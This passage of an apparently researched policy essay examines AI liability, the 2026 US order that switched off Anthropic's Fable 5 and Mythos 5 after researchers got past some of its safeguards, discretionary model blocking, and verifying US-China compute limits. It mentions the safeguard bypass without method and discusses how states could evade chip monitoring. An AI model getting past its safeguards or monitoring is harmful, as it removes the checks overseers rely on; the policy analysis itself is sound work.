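He suggests some laws to reduce this problem. A developer that loses a case could pay extra if it had not tried to discover and report the harm, or had not employed independent evaluators. Another law would penalize a developer found liable for a catastrophe if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable company already used and that plausibly would have prevented the catastrophe. A court could apply most of that rule by comparing the two companies, without working out the ideal precaution itself.

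Amodei, who supports compulsory testing, thinks complying with the rules should not shield a company from liability. A shield would give companies certainty, but it would also weaken their reason to act on dangers that they know about and the official tests miss, because they could release the model without fear of paying for the harm.

### Liability in a race

Liability has little direct effect on a country's lead because it does not make developers wait. If a developer that spends $50 billion a year expects to pay $2 billion in premiums and damages, its costs rise by 4%. By the same logarithmic reasoning as for safety rules, a country with ten times its rival's computing power would lose about 1.7% of its seven-month lead, or four days.

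The indirect effect could be larger, because liability is supposed to make developers more careful. If holding a model back for two months costs less than the damages it might avoid, an American company will hold it back. A Chinese rival has the same incentive only if it has assets that an American court can reach. Neither the court nor the parties to a lawsuit have to consider how the delay affects America's lead.

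Companies pay damages only after harm occurs, so liability prevents harm only if the prospect of paying influences them beforehand. Trout thinks many start-ups fear falling behind more than a rare disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a worse possibility, in which a company already facing a ruinous claim races even faster because it has little left to lose and a breakthrough might earn enough to save it. Major lawsuits can also take years, longer than the 9 to 18 months the takeoff period might last.

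Gan's model of the race gives a rough upper limit on what liability could achieve. When the three companies took full account of the danger they created but still competed for the commercial prize, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 33%. Perfect liability would have about the same effect, but real liability would achieve less because a catastrophe in the model destroys the value of all three companies, leaving them nothing to pay damages with.

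## What happens when officials may block models at their discretion?

An official with the power to block an AI model can act the same day, while a lawsuit over an AI system can take years. In June 2026 the US government used such a power against a frontier developer for the first time. Congress had not passed a law for this purpose, and officials published almost none of their reasons.

### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

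On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for checking new models. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones were covered. One clause stated that the scheme did not authorise any compulsory licence. Trump had postponed an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

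A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

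Two weeks later, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave them only to a small group of partners and shared the partners' names with officials. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

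The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August. They briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. It cited national security, confidential business information and legal privilege, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

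### What officials disclosed

| Action | Legal authority | Criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Anthropic, 12 June | Two export-control provisions, in a letter that Bloomberg published | None | None; Anthropic reports a verbal account |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, 26 June | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | None | None |
| Voluntary framework, 31 July | Executive order; legal analysis withheld | Withheld | No duty to publish results |

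The two export-control provisions fit the June order badly. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign national.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question to an American server and gets an answer, but the model stays on the server. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was already considering a bill to let the department regulate such access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government could answer that a foreign company can use its access to distil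 the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules exempt finished software from the controls on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though engineers can, with much effort, work out its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

The public has mainly Anthropic's account of the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that Commerce's letter gave no details of the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later tests of the Amazon technique on other models. Several weaker models, including one from China, found the same software flaws, and every model tested could write the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic trained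 a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company's view that these abilities were already widely available.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI, the government's testing centre, handled such assessments, and that Commerce did not need other departments to approve such an order, although they must approve an ordinary export licence. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them first.

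Kessler may be right about the risk, but outsiders cannot check. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House says parts of the evaluation are legitimately secret. A spokesperson added that officials would not necessarily publicize unclassified material either, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

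### Licensing in practice

The executive order rejected compulsory licensing, but critics on the left and right think the administration created it anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme involuntary preapproval, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it "de facto licensing".

Their best evidence is what officials have said. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In October, Emil Michael, vice-chair of the president's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a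 company that did not "cooperate" (Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*).

A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will hardly feel free to refuse a review. The administration can reply that no law penalises a developer for skipping it, and that the process has not been hostile. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman called OpenAI's review of its Astra model "productive". But the developer still faces the burden of a licence without the usual protections, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, whereas even China's filing and assessment system rests on published rules.

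### How often would officials block the wrong model?

Suppose officials screen 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Their test is right 80% of the time, whether a model is dangerous or safe. It flags 40 of the dangerous models and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 190 of the 950 safe models. If officials block every flagged model, they block 230, and only 40 of those, about 17%, are dangerous.

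An 83% error rate among blocked models sounds like a strong argument against blocking. But it depends on what each mistake costs. Let *M* be the cost of letting a dangerous model through and *F* the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking the models that fail is worthwhile when

40 × *M* > 190 × *F*,

which means when a missed danger costs more than 4.75 times as much as a false alarm. If the danger is a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, it surely does. If the danger is that a model finds minor software flaws that older models can find too, it may not.

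The result is very sensitive to how common dangerous models are.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Share of blocked models that are dangerous | Blocking pays if a missed danger costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 25 false alarms |
| 5% | 17% | 5 false alarms |
| 20% | 50% | 1 false alarm |

At the other extreme, a missed dangerous model could do so much harm that officials should also block the models that pass the test. If 5% of models are dangerous, this happens when one miss is more than 76 times as harmful as a false alarm. When a miss is between 4.75 and 76 times as harmful, the test is worth following, even though most of the models it stops are safe.

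An official with discretion chooses the values of *M* and *F* without having to tell anyone. She may set *M* too high because the public would blame her for a disaster, while other people bear the harm from her false alarms. She may set it too low if the president wants to win a race with China. False alarms can also make people less safe. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix their own security flaws had to stop for two weeks.

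### When officials dislike the company

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it blocked the company's models. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using those models could no longer do business with his department. Rasser reports that Emil Michael, then a senior Pentagon official, called Amodei a liar with a "god-complex".

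Two courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The two designations rest on different laws, so officials who lost under one could still rely on the other.

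The appeals ruling also came six months after the designation, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. Even if a developer wins in court after such a delay, its blocked model may no longer be worth selling.

None of this proves the June order was retaliation. The government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, though it had no comparable feud with that company, and the Center for American Progress acknowledges that another administration might have acted the same way against Anthropic. But nobody had to publish a reason for the order, so a retaliatory one could have looked the same from outside.

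Officials could also abuse their control over which trusted partners get early access to models. Of the 30 withheld records, 28 are messages to AI companies naming partners that officials had cleared. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could punish a developer whose model they consider "too woke". There is no evidence that either has happened, but the current secrecy would make both hard to detect.

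### What could limit the power?

Most of these critics would still let the government block a dangerous model. Anthropic itself asks for a law that allows this through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The proposals differ mainly in what officials would have to show and how soon.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish which capabilities trigger a review, how to tell an ordinary bug from a national emergency, how much notice companies get, and how they can appeal. Some secrecy is sensible, since a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to pass it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that governments have long published the thresholds for controlled encryption and computer hardware while keeping their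 assessment methods classified.

Experts would have to write such criteria and often apply them. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. An official could check that fairly easily by having testers put the same requests to older models. She would need more skill to check the other three, and should remember that the companies drafting the scale benefit from low scores.

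Rasser argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers designed for that purpose and protection against capture by industry. The June dispute ended with a better filter for Fable 5 and a list of approved users for Mythos 5, which suggests what some intermediate steps might be.

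Suppose that limiting a suspect model to approved users prevents 80% of the harm that a shutdown would prevent and causes a quarter of the losses. In the example of 1,000 models, the limit is worthwhile once missing a dangerous model is about 1.5 times as bad as wrongly shutting down a safe one. A full shutdown is better only when that ratio exceeds about 18. If officials could not limit access, they would have to choose between a shutdown and nothing across that range. However, they need expertise to know whether a milder remedy prevents most of the harm. An agency that cannot tell will tend to use whichever remedy is easiest to defend.

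The Atlantic Council article proposes that an order blocking a model require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, delivered to four congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Enforcing these deadlines takes little technical knowledge, but judging whether the evidence is new takes more. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days.

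ARI proposes a much shorter limit of 72 hours for emergency orders, which only senior officials in offices named by statute could issue. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during the court's expedited review, but not indefinitely. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

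Commerce sent its order to Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, so ARI's rule would have required the department to go to court by Monday. The judge would not need to understand frontier models to notice that the government had offered only a verbal account. Judging a detailed technical case would be harder, especially if much of it were classified, and the judge would have to rely on experts from both sides. The deadline could also lead a court to lift a justified order. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 took 87 days, so a court that expected a full explanation within a week or two would allow the release of some dangerous models.

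The Atlantic Council article also suggests letting the export-control bureau restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. This would separate the people who judge the danger from those who impose the restriction. It would help only if CAISI grew and had some protection from political pressure. In April, the White House forced out a CAISI director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his starting the job.

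### Is speed worth the uncertainty?

Speed is the strongest argument for discretion. Commerce acted three days after the models came out, and about a day after the reported bypass set off the dispute. If Fable 5 had been giving attackers new abilities, a regulator that had to propose a rule and invite comments would have acted months too late. Discretion also lets officials respond to dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria, which are likely in a field that changes so quickly.

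But little of this speed depended on secrecy. ARI's emergency order would also take effect immediately, and officials could still use it against an unforeseen danger if they could show a court that severe harm was imminent. The government would have to explain the order afterwards, when it had more time. Safeguards would slow the government mainly when it wanted to keep an order in force without presenting evidence.

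The June order had little direct effect on America's lead over China. Even if it had stopped all of Anthropic's research for 19 days, the company would have lost less than a tenth of a seven-month lead. In fact, only its foreign employees lost access to the two models, other developers carried on, and Chinese companies could not distil the models while they were offline. A review of up to 30 days before release also does little to shorten the lead, provided the developer can keep using the model for research. David Sacks nevertheless warned that America would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

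Unpredictability may do more damage over time. The June order treated a hospital in Canada and a military intelligence service in Russia alike because both were foreign. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 without warning has a reason to build its next product on a downloadable Chinese model that Washington cannot switch off. Each business that switches reduces the revenue available for American research. To limit the damage, Rasser proposes that allied governments recognise one another's security reviews, which they could do only if they knew what a review involved.

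The Atlantic Council article also warns that companies may share less with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. Outside researchers could also become more cautious about sharing what they find, since the June shutdown began with a report of a bypass. An unpredictable power to block models could therefore leave officials with less of the information they need to use it well.

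## Can rival states agree to limits and check them?

American officials can block an American model, but they can't stop a Chinese developer from training one. If only the United States halted frontier training, China would probably catch up in about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare, a legal publication, that a country trying to keep its lead could slow down by only a few months. An agreement that bound both countries would remove that time limit. The project's proposed agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

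Neither government would give up ten years on trust alone, because a country that kept training in secret while its rival obeyed could gain a decisive advantage. Each would need a way to verify that the other was complying.

### What each side has to check

Each country would have to know how many advanced chips the other had, what it was using them for, and whether it was hiding any.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier training needs large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that chips can't be copied like software. Only a few companies design advanced chips, and a few factories make them.

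It is harder to establish what the chips are doing, because the same chip can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. A government could report how much of its computing power goes to training, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking such totals will not be enough. Inspectors would need evidence about individual calculations.

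### How Plan A would work

Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, the American government makes good choices and other countries act in their own interests. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The United States and China take joint control of new chips. They tell designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the factories that supply them, to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors.
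2. They find the existing chips from sales records and from the enormous amounts of electricity that large data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can inspect the equipment that monitors them.
4. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still train and sell the models.
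5. In the mid-2030s they pause, when models are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make stronger AI safe.

Some data centres would only run models for customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are now. Training and research would happen in others, where companies would have to publish nearly everything they did. Auditors from both countries, and perhaps from Switzerland or Singapore, would make sure the records were complete.

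Publication is partly a response to Kokotajlo's worry that a regulator is just a few people, who may lack expertise or come under a company's influence. If all training were public, scientists anywhere could look for dangers that officials had missed. Officials would still have to judge where to set the capability ceiling and which published methods were too dangerous to use. A secret project could also read the published research.

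Under Plan A, the United States would give up most of its lead in computing power. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, reports that the United States would start with 80% of the world's total and China with 8%. By 2040 their shares would be 35% and 20%, so America's advantage would fall from ten to one to less than two to one. Alexander thinks China might accept partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it.

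### How to stop a data centre from training

Chips must exchange enormous updates during training, while a chatbot's answer is only a little text. Inspectors could therefore restrict a data centre to running models by removing the fast connections between its racks of chips and limiting the speed of the remaining ones.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each update uses one byte per parameter, and inspectors limit every rack to sending 10 megabytes a second. Sending one update takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If ordinary training shares an update every ten seconds, the limit makes training about 10,000 times slower.

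A determined cheat could do much better. The developers of Covenant-72B, a far smaller model, shared updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them to 1/146 of their full size of four bytes per parameter. With that method, the trillion-parameter model would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending the result, so training would be only about ten times slower. It is unclear how well the method works for a frontier model spread over thousands of racks.

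Inspectors would therefore want other checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic in and out of the racks. Isolated computers would then repeat a random sample of the calculations to check whether an approved model produced the output. If they repeat one calculation in 1,000, a cheat who runs 1,000 forbidden ones has a 37% chance of going undetected. With 5,000, the chance is below 1%. The method works only if the devices record everything and the inspectors can recognise a forbidden calculation.

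Governments could also wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a half-trained model was lost before anyone could save it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that any one of several strong measures, including this one, would probably make training infeasible with current methods. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a workaround, unless AI was speeding up their research. That exception is serious because governments are most likely to want an agreement when AI is speeding up research.

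### Which tools exist in 2026?

| Tool | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and electricity use | Where most large groups of chips are | Usable now, but can miss small or hidden sites |
| Inspectors at factories and data centres | Where new chips go, and whether chips are switched off | Usable now if governments allow access |
| Slower connections between racks | That a site cannot train efficiently | Feasible with existing equipment, but untested against the best evasion methods |
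| Recorded traffic and repeated calculations | That approved models produced the output | Designed, but not ready for use between rivals |
| Provable memory wipes | That no half-trained model remains | Early tests |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without revealing its contents | That a site ran an approved model, without exposing secrets | Research; in small tests, a proof took over a million times as long as the calculation |

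The engineering firm Amodo Design tried to wipe a server rack and prove that the data was gone. The wipe took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour, but that is still too slow to repeat the wipe every few minutes.

Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimated that data-centre verification was possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to run checks without leaking secrets. So few people are working on the problem that this effort has hardly begun.

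An agreement signed now would have to rely mainly on people inspecting buildings. An inspector can see that a chip has no power more easily than she can tell what it is calculating, so inspections might be enough for a short, complete halt at the largest sites, but they would not be enough for Plan A, in which most chips keep running.

### Hidden chips and the life of an agreement

China starts with about a tenth of America's computing power. If it hid the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors fail to find, those chips would have about 1/670 of America's computing power. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that research goes three times slower with ten times less computing power. By that rule, the secret project would be about 22 times slower than an American one, so a takeoff that would take one year in the United States would take 22 years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project's takeoff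 would take more than a decade.

However, a secret project will need fewer chips as chips and training methods improve. For example, if a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, inspectors can find any group of 1,000 or more, and the number needed halves every year, a secret project could escape detection after about six and a half years. If the number falls to a third every year, it could escape detection after just over four. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every such policy may have a breakdown point, at which training takes so little computing power that nobody can enforce the rules.

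Politics could end an agreement sooner. Alexander notes that the American-Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A gives its agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

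The parties would also need to agree in advance on when to relax the limits, a question Finke (2026) addresses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Without that agreement, one side might think the research had made stronger models safe while the other saw this claim as an excuse to race.

### Why unused computing power makes a collapse dangerous

Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres but hold back the software that could use the extra chips to create superintelligence. Forethought reads the plan as giving the world about 100 times as much AI computing power by 2033 as at the start of the decade, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use all of it at once.

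How much faster they would go is uncertain. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research three times faster, while Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate of a fivefold speedup. The table applies both figures to a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the extra chips.

| Growth in computing power | Takeoff if research is 3 times faster for each tenfold increase | Takeoff if it is 5 times faster |
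|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
| 100 times (2033) | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 4 to 5 days | 14 hours |

More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try. Each would know that a rival could reach superintelligence within days, and so would have a reason to break the agreement first.

Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. If an uncontrolled takeoff is almost certain to kill everyone, a failed agreement that makes it faster does little extra harm. It could do much more harm if computing shortages would otherwise have prevented a rapid takeoff, because the agreement would remove the shortage. There is also some doubt that pauses generally lead to sudden leaps. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no other technology that leapt ahead in this way after a pause, though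 few have gone through a comparable one.

### The threat to destroy the chips

Plan A includes a fail-safe in case the agreement collapses. New data centres would contain switches that let either country destroy them. Destroying them would return both sides to roughly the computing power they had at the start. In case someone disables the switches, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them. Kokotajlo thinks that without such a fail-safe, governments that feared a secret takeoff might fire missiles at each other's data centres, with a much greater risk of war.

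Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, or even hours, while the cheating country used millions of AI workers to look for flaws in the monitoring. The injured country might also decide not to punish the cheating for fear of retaliation, the same fear that stops a country from attacking in nuclear deterrence. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own and fall from more than half of America's computing power back to a tenth. The United States might already have copied its best new model to a safe place. To keep the Americans from rebuilding quickly, the two countries would also have to wreck the chip factories and robots that by then would make up most of both economies.

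As one fix, Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. A false alarm could then ruin two economies before anyone looked at the evidence.

Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and improving models slowly through better software. That would leave less unused computing power and be easier to reverse, since governments could add chips later but would struggle to destroy valuable ones. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that models improved this way may reason in forms that people cannot read.

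### A full halt or narrower cooperation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, wants governments to build an "off switch" and then use it. The switch would be the monitoring, legal powers and controls on specialised chips needed to stop frontier AI development everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing on when a halt should begin.

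MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban dangerous research. MIRI concedes that the treaty would end America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that verification could leak sensitive information, but it thinks racing would be worse.

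Officials could check a halt more easily than Plan A's gradual growth, because they would not have to keep measuring capabilities and raising a ceiling. The ban on research would be the hard part to check, since a few people working at a whiteboard leave little for inspectors to find. A cheat would also gain more from a hidden project under a halt, because lawful developers would not be moving ahead of it.

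Amodei, who rejects a halt, wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also wants a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. This approach would preserve the American lead, unlike Plan A and MIRI's treaty.

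But it gives China less reason to cooperate, as the Global Times' reaction showed. China's foreign ministry objected too, and a spokesman accused Amodei of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The day before, a senior Chinese security official had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries. Washington could offer China more chips in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls firmly in place, which leaves little room for such a trade.

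### Slowing down on condition that the rival follows

A country can also slow down first and promise to speed up again if its rival does not follow. The AI Futures Project would relax its proposed risk ceiling if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. This approach requires good intelligence about the rival but no treaty.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed while China keeps its pace. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month. If the Americans plan to resume full speed when it reaches four months, China has six months to slow down too. But if American intelligence is three months out of date, the lead will be down to two and a half months before they react. If their estimate of the lead is also two months too high, only half a month will be left. To be safe, the United States would have to resume much earlier, which would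 give China less time to respond.

If China slowed down as it ran out of American advances to copy, as Gan expects, the United States would have more time to find out whether China was cooperating.

American agencies would need to know about Chinese developers' unreleased models, the chips they rented abroad, and how much of their research AI had taken over. Satellite images can show a new data centre but not what it is computing. A strong new Chinese model would also be ambiguous evidence, because the company might have trained it before the government made any promise. If Washington mistook the model for cheating, the slowdown would end over a violation that had not happened.

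China would need equally good evidence that American companies had slowed down. Published audits under American rules could supply some of it, if Beijing believed the auditors. Kokotajlo regrets that in Plan A almost nothing important happens in the United States before the agreement with China. He now thinks an agreement is more likely if American rules come first.

### What governments have agreed so far

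President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for an international framework to manage AI risks. He also wanted the United States and China to hold talks like those between the United States and the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*.

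Three days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a modest version of those talks. Their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel doesn't slow either country, so it doesn't use up any of the lead.

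Neither government explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Without a definition, either government can decide that an embarrassing event does not count. Trump also said he would not share AI advances with China because the United States was so far ahead, which is a bad sign for any plan that requires publishing research.

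In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from their meeting included that agreement. Such an agreement would also be extremely hard to verify. According to the Oxford report, checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles, since no army wants its rival to inspect them.

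IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Countries with national AI institutes would work on these problems together. For example, engineers from both sides could try to evade the monitoring at a data centre that held no secrets. They would learn which monitoring tools worked without either government first having to promise a slowdown.

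Britain is seeking a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Burnham will have to persuade Trump, who opposes globalism, to accept independent checks.
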